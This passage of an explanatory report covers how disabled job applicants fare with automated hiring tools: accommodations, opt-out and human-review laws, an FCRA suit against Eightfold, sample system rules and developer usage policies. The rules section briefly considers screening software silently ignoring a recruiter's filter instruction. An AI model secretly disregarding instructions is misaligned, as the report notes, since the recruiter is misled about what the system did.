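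Criteria's guide gives the most specific advice on what to change. It says a timed cognitive test designed for sighted people is inappropriate for someone with a sight impairment, and suggests a work sample or interview instead. If an autistic candidate has difficulty reading emotional cues, it advises the employer to skip the emotional intelligence test and move the candidate to the next stage. Criteria and the ACLU seem to agree that such a test can be wrong for some autistic applicants. But Criteria's procedure requires the applicant to disclose the difficulty first. A candidate who doesn't want to tell the employer can instead speak to Criteria's psychologists, who then recommend an adjustment.

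### Why applicants do not ask

Some applicants don't ask for accommodations because they cannot find out what is available. NBC DFW reports on a study of disabled workers who tried digital hiring tests, in which the problems included accommodations that were absent or hard to find. The wording of a question can also discourage applicants from asking. TestGorilla's question about disability refers to conditions that affect "memory or concentration". The company advises deaf applicants to answer "yes" to get more time, but Dempsey could reasonably answer "no" and never learn that she could have had it.

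Others know how to ask for an accommodation but fear the consequences. D.K., for example, feared asking to skip her interview. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Digitized Hiring Assessments on Disabled Workers* that digital tests may force applicants to reveal disabilities. Such caution is reasonable, given how employers responded to disclosed disabilities in the accounting experiment by Ameri and colleagues.

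These sources explain people's reasons but cannot show how many applicants stay silent. An employer that receives two requests from 1,000 applicants therefore cannot conclude that only two people needed a change.

### Adjustments open to everyone

Employers can avoid some of this by giving all applicants the same flexibility. Criteria's software lets an employer give every candidate for a job time and a half. If everyone has the longer limit, nobody can infer anything about an applicant's health from a tag showing the extra time, and no applicant has to send a doctor's letter to get it.

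The 20-minute limit on the chart test holds Dempsey to 16 correct answers. If everyone had 30 minutes, she would reach 27 of the 30 questions and get about 24 right. The cutoff at the 40th percentile is about 20, so she would pass without telling anyone about her eyesight.

She would still score three points below the 27 she could get with enough time, so she would miss out on an interview if the insurer required at least 26 correct answers. The other applicants might also use the extra ten minutes to correct mistakes. If their scores rose and the insurer raised its cutoff to match, Dempsey would lose part of her gain. The old percentiles would be out of date in any case. A pass mark based on what the job requires would avoid that problem.

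Extra time is also unsuitable when the job requires speed. Under the EEOC's manual, as reproduced by Corada, a visual impairment may be a reason for extra time, but an employer can keep a time limit if speed is one of the skills the test is meant to measure.

An employer also cannot offer every accommodation to every applicant. A sign-language interpreter or a human reader has to be arranged for a particular person, and an autistic applicant may need to skip a test that other applicants take. Flexible settings reduce the number of people who have to ask, but the employer still needs someone like Ruiz to handle the remaining requests. It must still accommodate individuals even if the standard process suits nearly everyone.

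Optional settings protect privacy less well than a change that applies to every applicant. If only disabled people choose the longer test, a recruiter who can see that choice will learn almost as much as from a medical letter. TestGorilla's practice of hiding the choice from recruiters prevents this, as long as completion times are hidden too.

### Software that sorts accommodation requests

In August 2026, Government Executive's *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* reported on a Labor Department plan to use AI for accommodation requests from its own staff. Employees described a backlog of hundreds of requests, and a union official put it at almost a thousand. Some people had waited more than a year. One had permission to work from home but was still waiting for an ergonomic chair.

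An internal memo included a complaint that staff had to "engage substantively with every request regardless of completeness or likely outcome". The department was considering four uses of AI. It expected AI to sort requests by complexity and document quality, flag missing or inconsistent medical evidence, and send employees updates and questions automatically. AI might also assess whether an accommodation would work for someone's limitation and suggest equally effective alternatives. Staff would still make the decisions.

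Jodi Hershey, a former accommodation specialist at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, told Government Executive that the delays are real and that AI could help employees through the process. But she doubted that human approval would be much of a safeguard. If software has already sorted the case and proposed an answer, she said, "the human is grading the algorithm's homework". She also said that people with little documentation often have the least access to good healthcare, so sorting could send them to the back of the queue.

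The effect of software on accommodation requests depends on whether it saves staff time or only changes the order of their work. Suppose 18 well-documented and six poorly documented requests arrive each week, and staff can decide 20. The backlog grows by four a week whatever the order. If staff take requests as they come, both groups share the delay. If the software puts the well-documented requests first, staff decide all 18 but only two of the others, and after ten weeks 40 people with poorly documented requests are waiting. If the software saved enough time for staff to decide 24 a week, no backlog would build up.

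The department could also reduce the harm of waiting by offering interim accommodations, but House lawmakers have said that it rarely considers them and that staff shortages have contributed to the delays (Heckman, 2026, *Labor’s disability accommodation delays under scrutiny by House lawmakers*). It may also be adding to its own workload. By October it planned to review existing accommodations every year and might ask employees for new medical documents (Heckman, 2026, *Disability accommodations at Labor get extra scrutiny with annual reviews*).

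Letting AI judge whether an accommodation would be effective is riskier than letting it send reminders. Time and a half seems to give Dempsey enough time for the written problems, but her conversation with Ruiz revealed the trouble with replaying sentences. A program that read only her doctor's letter would have missed it. Medical records also contain far more information than a sorting program needs, and an employment lawyer warned Government Executive about the privacy risk of processing them with AI.

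The plan concerns employees and has no published results. An employer that sorted applicants' requests this way would have less time to correct a mistake, because the job might be filled within weeks. But automation is much safer when it can only grant a request. TestGorilla's setup page already works this way. An error there gives someone a few unneeded minutes, whereas a wrongful refusal could keep a disabled applicant from getting the job. The insurer's chatbot could give Dempsey time and a half immediately and leave Ruiz to decide whether she needs more.

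## Opting out of automated screening and asking for human review

Some applicants who want to avoid a timed test or recorded interview are not disabled, or do not want the employer to know that they are. Carol Dempsey can ask the insurer for double time, but she has to reveal a medical reason to get it. An opt-out would spare her that, because she could ask for any reason to be assessed without the automated system.

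People often confuse opting out of automated screening with the rights to notice, human review and accommodation. Notice means telling applicants that software will assess them. Human review means that a person reconsiders a rejected application. Accommodation means changing the assessment for a disabled applicant, and the employer may still use the software.

| Right | Who may use it | When | Whether the employer must agree |
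|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Applicants covered by New York City or Illinois law, and from January 2027 by California or Colorado law | Before the assessment, and in Colorado also after a rejection | Yes, without a request |
| Opt-out | Applicants for Illinois jobs, for AI analysis of recorded videos; from January 2027, Californians applying to larger companies | Before the assessment, and in California also during it | In Illinois, yes, but it need not offer another route; in California, yes, unless an exception applies |
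| Human review | From January 2027, applicants covered by Colorado law, and Californians whose employer offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | After a rejection | In Colorado, only as far as is "commercially reasonable"; in California, yes |
| Accommodation | Disabled applicants anywhere in the United States, if the employer has at least 15 employees | At any point in the application | Yes, if the change is reasonable and causes no undue hardship |

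A disabled applicant can also ask to skip the software as an accommodation. The employer may offer a different accommodation instead, if it works.

### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, CIO Dive reported. The audits cover race and sex but not disability.

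The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the city's rules for applying the law do not require an employer to provide one. If Dempsey asks the insurer to have a recruiter read her application instead, the insurer can refuse, unless her request also counts as a request for accommodation under the ADA.

Employers can also avoid the law altogether. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, it applies only if the software plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can treat itself as exempt if its managers play that role. Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants have little chance to check it.

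The first of two relevant Illinois laws, in force since 2020, covers recorded video interviews for jobs based in the state. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, an employer must explain the AI analysis to applicants and obtain their consent before the interview. It may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented. Applicants can therefore opt out of the analysis, but the provision does not require the employer to have a person watch the video instead, or even to consider applicants who refuse.

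The second law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to give notice when they use it in recruitment or hiring. It creates no right to opt out or to have a person review a rejection. In disability cases, it applies even to employers with only one employee. The drafting is awkward because employers must notify "an employee", and the Act's definition of that word mentions applicants for apprenticeships but no other job applicants. Lawyers at Seyfarth still read the duty as covering applicants, which makes sense for a rule about recruitment.

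State officials proposed rules on such details in May 2026 but withdrew them on June 2, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). They do not appear to have issued new ones. The draft would have required notices to name the product and its vendor, give a contact for questions and mention the right to request an accommodation. That last item would have been the most useful to Dempsey, since a notice saying only that the insurer uses AI gives her no reason to think she can change anything.

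### How many New York employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that New York City requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

The other employers may have complied with the law. Some probably didn't use such software, and others may have decided that their managers played the predominant role. The city also lets employers send the notice by email, which a search of websites would miss. Still, 4% is far below the 35% of hiring managers who reported AI screening or ranking in Resume Genius's later national poll. Either many employers are ignoring the law or it exempts most of the screening that applicants encounter.

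An official audit at least partly supports the first explanation. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while DiNapoli's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

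The auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints. This is a serious weakness because the law depends on applicants to report violations, and when an employer posts no notice, applicants do not know they have anything to report. DiNapoli makes the same connection in a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, so its record may improve.

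### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California's privacy rules come closest to a general right to opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply mainly to medium and large for-profit employers, according to the law firm Littler. The insurer would probably have to follow them if Dempsey lived in California. The rules don't cover much of an insurer's customer data, but the agency gives the example of an insurer that must comply for the information it collects from employees and job applicants.

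Where the opt-out applies, the employer must offer at least two ways to use it, including an online form linked from the notice, and cannot require the applicant to open an account. It must tell her beforehand how it will decide her application if she opts out, and let her confirm that it has processed her request. If she opts out before the software has processed her data, the employer may not start processing it. If she opts out later, the employer must stop within 15 business days and tell its vendors to stop too. The employer may not retaliate against her for opting out.

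Most employers will be able to avoid offering an opt-out. The rules define automated decision-making technology as software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the employer acts on the output without human involvement. The rules do not apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret the score, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without opening the applications should not meet that test.

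An employer whose software falls under the rules can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. The employer must then appoint a reviewer who can overturn the decision and who considers whatever the applicant submits. Dempsey could explain her 14-month gap in an appeal, but only after the software had rejected her for it.

Under another exception, specific to hiring, the employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal. The employer qualifies if it uses the software solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Nearly every vendor would say this describes its product. If the insurer's gap filter violates disability law, the insurer cannot properly rely on the exception. But the insurer itself first decides whether its software qualifies, and Dempsey would have to challenge that decision afterwards, for instance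 through a sworn complaint to the agency.

Applicants keep the right of access even when one of these exceptions applies, as long as the software falls under the rules. If an applicant asks, the employer must explain in plain language how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how the employer used it, though the employer can withhold trade secrets. Dempsey might therefore learn that the software credited her with seven years' experience, or that her gap lowered her score. For many applicants, this right could be more useful than the opt-out because it gives them evidence for a discrimination claim.

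### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). The new law generally applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*), so applicants cannot use it yet.

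Colorado's new law gives applicants more rights after a decision than before it. Before a decision, the employer only has to display a notice, and a link is enough, according to Ogletree. If software materially influenced a rejection, the employer must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. "Materially influence" appears to be a broader test than California's. If a recruiter considers a score carefully, California's rules would not apply, but the score could still have influenced the decision enough for Colorado's to apply.

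The rejected applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for "meaningful human review". Holland & Knight (2026) say the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the system's limitations and not default to its output. The right to correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Dempsey could therefore have the figure corrected if the parser recorded seven years' experience instead of nine, but she would need the review if a model rated her poorly because of her gap.

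The value of that review will depend on the words "to the extent commercially reasonable". A retailer that rejects 50,000 people might call human review commercially unreasonable, but an insurer that receives 30 requests a year could hardly do so. Only the attorney general can enforce this law, so rejected applicants cannot sue under it. The privacy group EPIC criticises that limit and the law's many exemptions. Even a successful review may come too late, because the employer has up to 30 days just to explain the rejection and could fill the job in that time.

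European law gives applicants somewhat stronger rights. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where an exception applies, such as explicit consent, they can usually still demand human intervention and contest the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a European employer might not avoid the rule just by having a recruiter click "reject" after the software has scored someone.

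### What happens after an applicant opts out

Neither employers nor regulators seem to publish figures on how many applicants opt out of automated screening or how they fare. The nearest evidence is Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, where 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer over a human one. But these applicants knew that a human interviewer was available, while someone who ticks "opt out" on a form may not know what the alternative is.

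Applicants who opt out may be put in a slower queue, which can lower their chances even if the recruiter reads every application fairly. Suppose that 800 equally qualified people apply for 80 first interviews, and 40 of them opt out. Under equal treatment, everyone would have a 10% chance. But if the recruiter fills 72 places from the software's list before reading the opt-out applications, and then gives the remaining 728 people an equal chance at the last eight places, each person who opted out has a chance of about 1%.

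The application may also go unread. Many recruiters sort applicants by score, and a program may place a missing score below the lowest one. A recruiter who stops at number 50 will not reach Dempsey's application, although neither the software nor a person has rated her unsuitable.

If a recruiter does read the application, an "opted out" label may affect how they read it. They might guess that the applicant is disabled or difficult, or suspect that the application is fake, a reason many employers in Greenhouse's survey gave for screening people out. The opt-out would then protect Dempsey's privacy little better than a request for extra time would.

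To treat applicants who opt out equally, the insurer would have to read their applications before it fills the interview places, answer them by the same date as everyone else, and apply the same criteria. If other applicants must show that they can interpret charts, those who opt out need another way to show it, such as working through a few charts with one of the insurer's analysts. Otherwise, the recruiter has only the résumé to judge them by, and opting out could hurt someone like Dempsey, who might have made up for her employment gap with a strong test result.

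The recruiter should also have the same information about everyone in the batch. The insurer could mix the 40 applications with 40 others chosen at random and hide the scores on those, so that the recruiter couldn't tell from a missing score who had opted out. The insurer could also compare the recruiter's decisions on the random 40 with the software's to check whether the two routes apply similar standards.

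### Whether reviewers overrule the software

Human review is a remedy only if the reviewer sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Experiments on hiring suggest that people often follow an AI recommendation even when it is biased. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not reviewing appeals, and the study concerned race, so it does not show how often a reviewer would overlook a penalty for disability. But a recruiter reviewing her own company's rejection may have a personal stake in defending it, which the participants did not have.

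More accurate screening software can make human reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those with the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. This is a particular problem for atypical candidates, because recruiters learn to trust a system that is right about most applicants and may then trust it on the unusual application it gets wrong.

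Time pressure has a similar effect. If the insurer's software rejects 720 of 800 applicants and one recruiter has eight hours to confirm the rejections, she has 40 seconds for each. She could not seriously weigh the primary evidence that Colorado's law requires reviewers to consider.

A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the score will probably do better than one who sees the score first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they received the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, so employers may be tempted to drop them. Participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with recruiters to see whether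 the results hold in hiring.

Even an independent reviewer cannot correct a bad measurement by rescoring the same test. If Dempsey runs out of time on the chart test, a reviewer who rechecks her answers will arrive at the same low score. But a reviewer with her whole file might notice that she left the last 12 questions blank and ask why. An employer could make checking for blank answers and asking about them a routine part of reviewing a test score.

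### Cost, volume and consistency

The work that an opt-out creates for employers depends mainly on how many applicants use it. Employers object that they bought the software because they could not read every application, and that an opt-out forces them to. But if an employer receives 800 applications and a recruiter spends three minutes on each, reading them all takes 40 hours, while reading only the 40 from people who opted out takes two. Appeals can take more time, since a careful review takes longer than a first reading. If 720 applicants were rejected and a tenth of them appealed, reviews of 15 minutes each would take 18 hours.

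Those numbers could rise sharply if opting out took no effort. Applicants already use AI to send applications in bulk, and the same tools could tick the opt-out box every time. California lets applicants authorise someone else to opt out for them, but the employer may require signed permission and may deny a request if it has a reasonable, documented belief that the request is fraudulent. An employer could also limit full human review to applicants who meet the job's basic requirements, as long as those requirements do not screen out disabled people.

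The objection about consistency is harder to answer. Human reviewers differ from one another, and the exceptions they make do not always improve hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers overruled the test's recommendations, the less time their hires stayed in the job. An employer could reasonably conclude that its recruiters should defer to a good test.

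That finding concerns managers' choices across ordinary applicants, and length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. It provides little evidence about cases in which the software had wrong or missing information, where review is most likely to help. The insurer could limit inconsistency by having reviewers use written criteria and record specific software errors, such as "the parser omitted two years of work," rather than preferences, such as "seems like a good fit."

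Business groups also object to who makes the rules. In comments on California's draft, the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the privacy agency was exceeding its authority and doing work that belonged to the legislature and the governor. It also warned of harm to consumers. The argument about authority concerns which part of government should regulate automated decisions, and it doesn't change an applicant's interest in an accurate assessment.

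### The credit-reporting claim against Eightfold

A lawsuit under a much older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, could give applicants another way to see and dispute a score. On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose hiring software large employers use. The complaint in Towards Justice's *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* relies mainly on that act, along with two California laws. They filed in a California state court, and the case is now in federal court.

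The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than credit, because a "consumer report" can include information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a company assembles or evaluates for an employer. Before getting such a report, the employer must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the company that produced the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

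Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold produces such reports in secret. Their complaint describes scores from 0 to 5 for an applicant's "likelihood of success", according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software also allegedly attaches labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads the application. The plaintiffs say they had no chance to correct inaccuracies.

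Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argued it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, and is not a consumer reporting agency. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

Much may depend on where Eightfold gets its data. If it only compares a résumé with a job description, it resembles a company that sells employers a tool for reading their own files. But *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Eightfold also collects data from online sources, including social media profiles. A company that adds outside information and sells the resulting assessment looks more like a background-check firm. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said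 in 2024 guidance that algorithmic scores for employers can be consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants would not have to show discrimination or disclose a disability to use these rights. They would also see the report before the employer rejected them, earlier than they would receive Colorado's explanation. While the job was still open, Dempsey could point out that she has nine years' experience, not seven. A low score would be harder to dispute because it is a prediction, and Eightfold could argue that an applicant's disagreement alone does not make a prediction inaccurate.

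## Writing rules for how the system should behave

A behaviour specification is a written list of what a screening system must and must not do in stated situations, such as when it receives a résumé with a 14-month gap. It gives engineers instructions that a legal right to an accommodation or a human review does not. AI developers now publish such documents, often called model specs, for their general-purpose models, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. An employer or vendor can write a much narrower specification for hiring.

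Each rule needs a trigger, a required action, a list of forbidden actions, a person who takes over and a record. The software has to be able to detect the trigger without guessing about anyone's health. For example, a rule can apply when an applicant says a problem is related to a screen reader, but not when an applicant "seems disabled". Forbidden actions need their own list because a chatbot could forward Carol Dempsey's request correctly and still let the transcript reach the program that scores her.

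### Ten sample rules

The coordinator in these rules is someone like Ana Ruiz at the insurer, who handles accommodation requests and does not score applicants. "Law" in the last column means a legal duty already applies, although no statute specifies the exact software steps.

| Trigger | The system must | It must not | Who takes over | What it records | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant states a disability on the form or résumé | Keep the statement from the scorer and show her how to request an accommodation | Lower her score or ask about the condition | Coordinator, if she asks for a change | That it gave her the contact details | Law, but keeping the statement from the scorer is a proposal |
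| The résumé has an unexplained gap | Credit the work on both sides of the gap and report only the dates | Guess the reason or ask about health | Recruiter, if the job needs recent practice | The dates and the lines they came from | Law on health questions; the rest is a proposal |
| She links a problem with the test to a health condition or an assistive device, in any words | Stop the clock and forward the request the same day | Treat it as a technical fault or insist on a form first | Coordinator | Her words and the time, in a confidential file | Law on responding; the same-day limit is a proposal |
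| The parser finds no text, or dates that conflict | Show her the extracted fields and let her correct them | Fill in missing facts or score a blank as zero | Recruiter, if the fields are still wrong | The original file and each correction | Proposal |
| Speech recognition falls below a set confidence level | Withhold the score and let her correct the transcript or answer in writing | Score the faulty transcript | Interviewer, who listens to the recording | The confidence level and both transcripts | Law on measuring the skill and not a speech impairment; the method is a proposal |
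| She opts out | Stop scoring her and tell her what happens next | Ask why or rank her last | Recruiter, by the same deadline as for everyone else | The time of the opt-out, where the recruiter cannot see it | Law in some Illinois cases and, from January 2027, some California ones; otherwise a proposal |
| She mentions a diagnosis in an interview | Return to the job-related question and cut the diagnosis before scoring | Ask about the diagnosis or put it in the summary | Coordinator, if she describes an obstacle | That it made a cut, but not what it cut | Law on questions; the cut is a proposal |
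| She leaves the last questions of a timed test blank | Ask whether she needs an accommodation | Finalise the score before she replies | Coordinator | The number of blanks and her reply | Proposal |
| A recruiter tells it to reject people with gaps | Pause, explain the risk and ask which recent skill the job needs | Apply the filter, or pretend to | A reviewer in HR or the legal department | The instruction, the decision and the reason | Proposal, to prevent unlawful screening out |
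| A result would end someone's application | Send the application to a trained reviewer | Send the rejection itself | The reviewer, who can change the result | The reviewer's own reason | Proposal |

The recruiter's instruction is the most debatable entry. The ADA does not ban gap filters outright, and software can't judge whether a particular job justifies one. The system could reply: "I haven't applied this filter, because it may reject people whose gaps come from a disability. Does the job need a particular kind of recent experience? I can look for database work in the past three years." If the recruiter still wants the filter, someone with authority over hiring policy decides.

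An employer could fairly object that it knows the job, bears the legal responsibility and did not buy software to have its instructions questioned, but a single pause takes little time because a recruiter sets up a filter once and it then applies to every applicant. The worst response would be for the software to silently ignore the instruction. The recruiter would then believe that everyone on the list had an unbroken history, and might later reject Dempsey as someone the filter should have removed.

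The rule on unexplained gaps forbids even charitable guesses. An instruction to "interpret gaps charitably" may lead a language model to write that Dempsey took 14 months of parental leave. A recruiter who later hears that she was having medical treatment could conclude that she lied. A correct guess is no better, because a summary that mentions a probable illness gives the recruiter health information that Dempsey left out. The model should write only what the application shows, such as "No employer listed from March 2024 to May 2025; no reason given."

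### Five designs and one applicant

The rules depend on larger choices about what information the software may have and how much it may decide. The insurer could combine any of the five designs below. The results for the chart test assume its usual 20-minute limit and the pass mark of about 20 correct answers.

| Design | Dempsey's 14-month gap | Her chart test | Whether she must disclose her disability |
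|---|---|---|---|
| Hide disability information from the scorer | Still lowers her score | 16 correct, a fail | No |
| Use the information to adjust the process but not the score | Still lowers her score, unless she explains it and the insurer drops the penalty | 27 correct with double time, a pass | Yes |
| Give everyone flexible formats | Still lowers her score | About 24 correct with a 30-minute limit, a pass | No |
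| Send unusual cases to a person | A recruiter considers it | 16 correct, unless someone notices the 12 blank answers | Not at first |
| Do not automate rejection | Still lowers her place in the list | A recruiter sees a failing score | No |

Hiding the information is the simplest design and the easiest to check. A model cannot penalise a label it never receives, and the audits described earlier found that many models do penalise such labels. But deleting Dempsey's volunteer work would also delete evidence in her favour. If the software replaces only the names of disability groups with "removed", that word becomes a disability label. It would be better to replace every applicant's volunteer organisations with neutral descriptions, such as "taught spreadsheets at a charity".

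Even careful editing leaves proxies for disability. The employment gap remains, and a degree from a college for deaf students or an unusually long completion time might remain too. A developer who removed every proxy would also remove much of the career history that the employer needs. It makes more sense to ask whether the job requires each feature. An analyst's job doesn't require unbroken employment, so the insurer can drop the gap penalty for everyone. That would help Dempsey more with her gap than any of the five designs.

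The design that adjusts only the process follows the ADA most closely. The employer learns enough to measure the applicant properly and then holds her to the usual standard. This design is also the only one of the five that gets Dempsey her full 27 correct answers. However, it helps only applicants who are willing to ask for an accommodation, and somebody has to keep two sets of information apart for as long as the application lasts.

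If flexible formats are open to everyone, applicants who never ask for an accommodation can use them too, and the employer doesn't have to decide who deserves them. But some applicants, perhaps including Dempsey, would still need an individual change.

The case for sending unusual applications to a person is that a person can contact the applicant to find out what is missing. A model trained on past hires has few examples of analysts who magnify their screens, and it cannot call an applicant to ask. But many applicants are unusual in some way. Suppose the insurer flags six things, such as gaps, foreign degrees and self-employment, and each flag applies to 10% of applicants independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of applicants have at least one flag. Out of 800 applications, the recruiter would receive about 375, which would take nearly 19 hours to review at three minutes each.

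Referred applicants may wait in a slower second track while the software fills the interview list with people whose careers look conventional. The insurer can prevent this by sending no invitations until both tracks have finished, though everyone then waits for the slower one. It can also shorten the slower track by flagging only what the software handles badly. For example, if the parser has read a career gap correctly and the scorer ignores gaps, the gap is not a reason to refer the applicant.

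The argument for banning automated rejection is that an interviewer will probably notice if software wrongly advances an applicant, but nobody at the company may ever find out if it wrongly rejects her. The ban is easy to evade, however, because software that ranks Dempsey 240th has in practice rejected her if the recruiter reads only the top 50. The ban works only if an application that nobody opened counts as an automated rejection. The insurer would then have to read all 800 applications or admit that it automates rejection.

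The insurer could sensibly drop the gap penalty, give everyone 30 minutes, offer more time through Ruiz, and keep disability information from the scorer. It would then need people mainly to handle failed measurements and proposed rejections. Most of these changes would cost less than a single lawsuit, and Dempsey could get a fair result.

### When the software should decline to score

A system can decline to score an applicant and refer her to a person, which researchers call abstention. It first has to detect that something is wrong, and simple checks catch many problems. A parser can find that a file contains no text or that an applicant apparently started a job before leaving school, and a test program can count the unanswered questions at the end of a test.

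Other checks are statistical. Many speech recognition programs attach a probability to each word, and a low average suggests a poor transcript. A résumé matcher can measure how much an application differs from everything in its training data. A language model can score the same facts in two layouts, and if the score changes from 81 to 62, neither score is very trustworthy. Chen and Xiao's results suggest that this check would often find such changes. Asking a language model to rate its own confidence is a weaker check, because the rating is more generated text and may not track the model's errors.

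All of these checks miss some mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. In the earlier example of the deaf applicant, a program that dropped the word "not" might have assigned high probabilities to every word it kept. Dempsey's 16 correct answers also look like any other low score unless the software counts blank answers.

The employer also has to choose a confidence threshold for referrals. Suppose 200 applicants record interviews and 20 of the transcripts contain errors that would change the score. The table shows what might happen at three confidence levels, assuming each referral takes 15 minutes of a recruiter's time.

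| The system declines to score below | Interviews referred | Faulty transcripts among them | Faulty transcripts scored anyway | Recruiter's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% confidence | 10 | 8 | 12 | 2.5 hours |
| 80% confidence | 28 | 14 | 6 | 7 hours |
| 90% confidence | 70 | 18 | 2 | 17.5 hours |

Each step up catches fewer errors for the effort. Moving from 70% to 80% adds 18 referrals and finds six more faulty transcripts, a third of the total added. Moving from 80% to 90% adds 42 referrals and finds only four, or about 10%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on a simple comparison:

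refer if (chance that the score is wrong) × (cost of a wrong score) > (cost of a review)

If a review costs $10 and the employer puts the cost of a wrong score at $200, it should refer an applicant for review whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Moving to 90% is then worth the cost. If the employer puts the cost of a wrong score at $50, the break-even chance is 20%, and it would stop at 80%. The dollar figure therefore determines how many people with unusual speech get a review. An employer that counts only its own losses will choose too low a figure, because it pays for the review while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong score.

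### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of employers

Companies that build screening tools on a commercial language model are also bound by contract to follow the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among its high-risk uses. Before a customer acts on a recommendation about a candidate from one of Anthropic's Claude models, someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in that field and the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it. The customer must also tell the applicant clearly that AI helped produce the decision.

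Anthropic lets customers skip the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for advancing a job candidate. This is reasonable because giving one applicant an interview place leaves one fewer for the others.

Anthropic's high-risk requirements do not cover a fixed rule that the model applies without judging the individual. An employer that has Claude reject everyone with an employment gap of more than six months could therefore argue that no review is necessary, even though the filter is crude. But Anthropic separately forbids illegal uses and disability discrimination, so an unlawful filter is still prohibited.

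OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in employment without human review. They do not exempt fixed rules, but they do not define review. A recruiter who confirms 720 rejections at 40 seconds each might satisfy OpenAI's wording but probably not Anthropic's. OpenAI also prohibits profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes, which would seem to rule out software that guesses that an illness caused Dempsey's gap.

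OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict emotion recognition, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions "in the workplace", which may not cover job interviews. Anthropic's ban isn't limited to particular settings, so a vendor could not use Claude to score how nervous an applicant sounds without breaking the rule. A test such as Emotify is different because it measures how well the applicant recognises other people's emotions.

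Neither policy mentions accommodation or gives applicants a right to opt out. The policies are also hard for applicants to use. Anthropic invites reports of biased output and can suspend a customer, but it does not require the customer to name the model, so Dempsey might not know which company to write to. And the policies do not apply to a vendor that trained its own model on past hires.

### Whose instruction prevails

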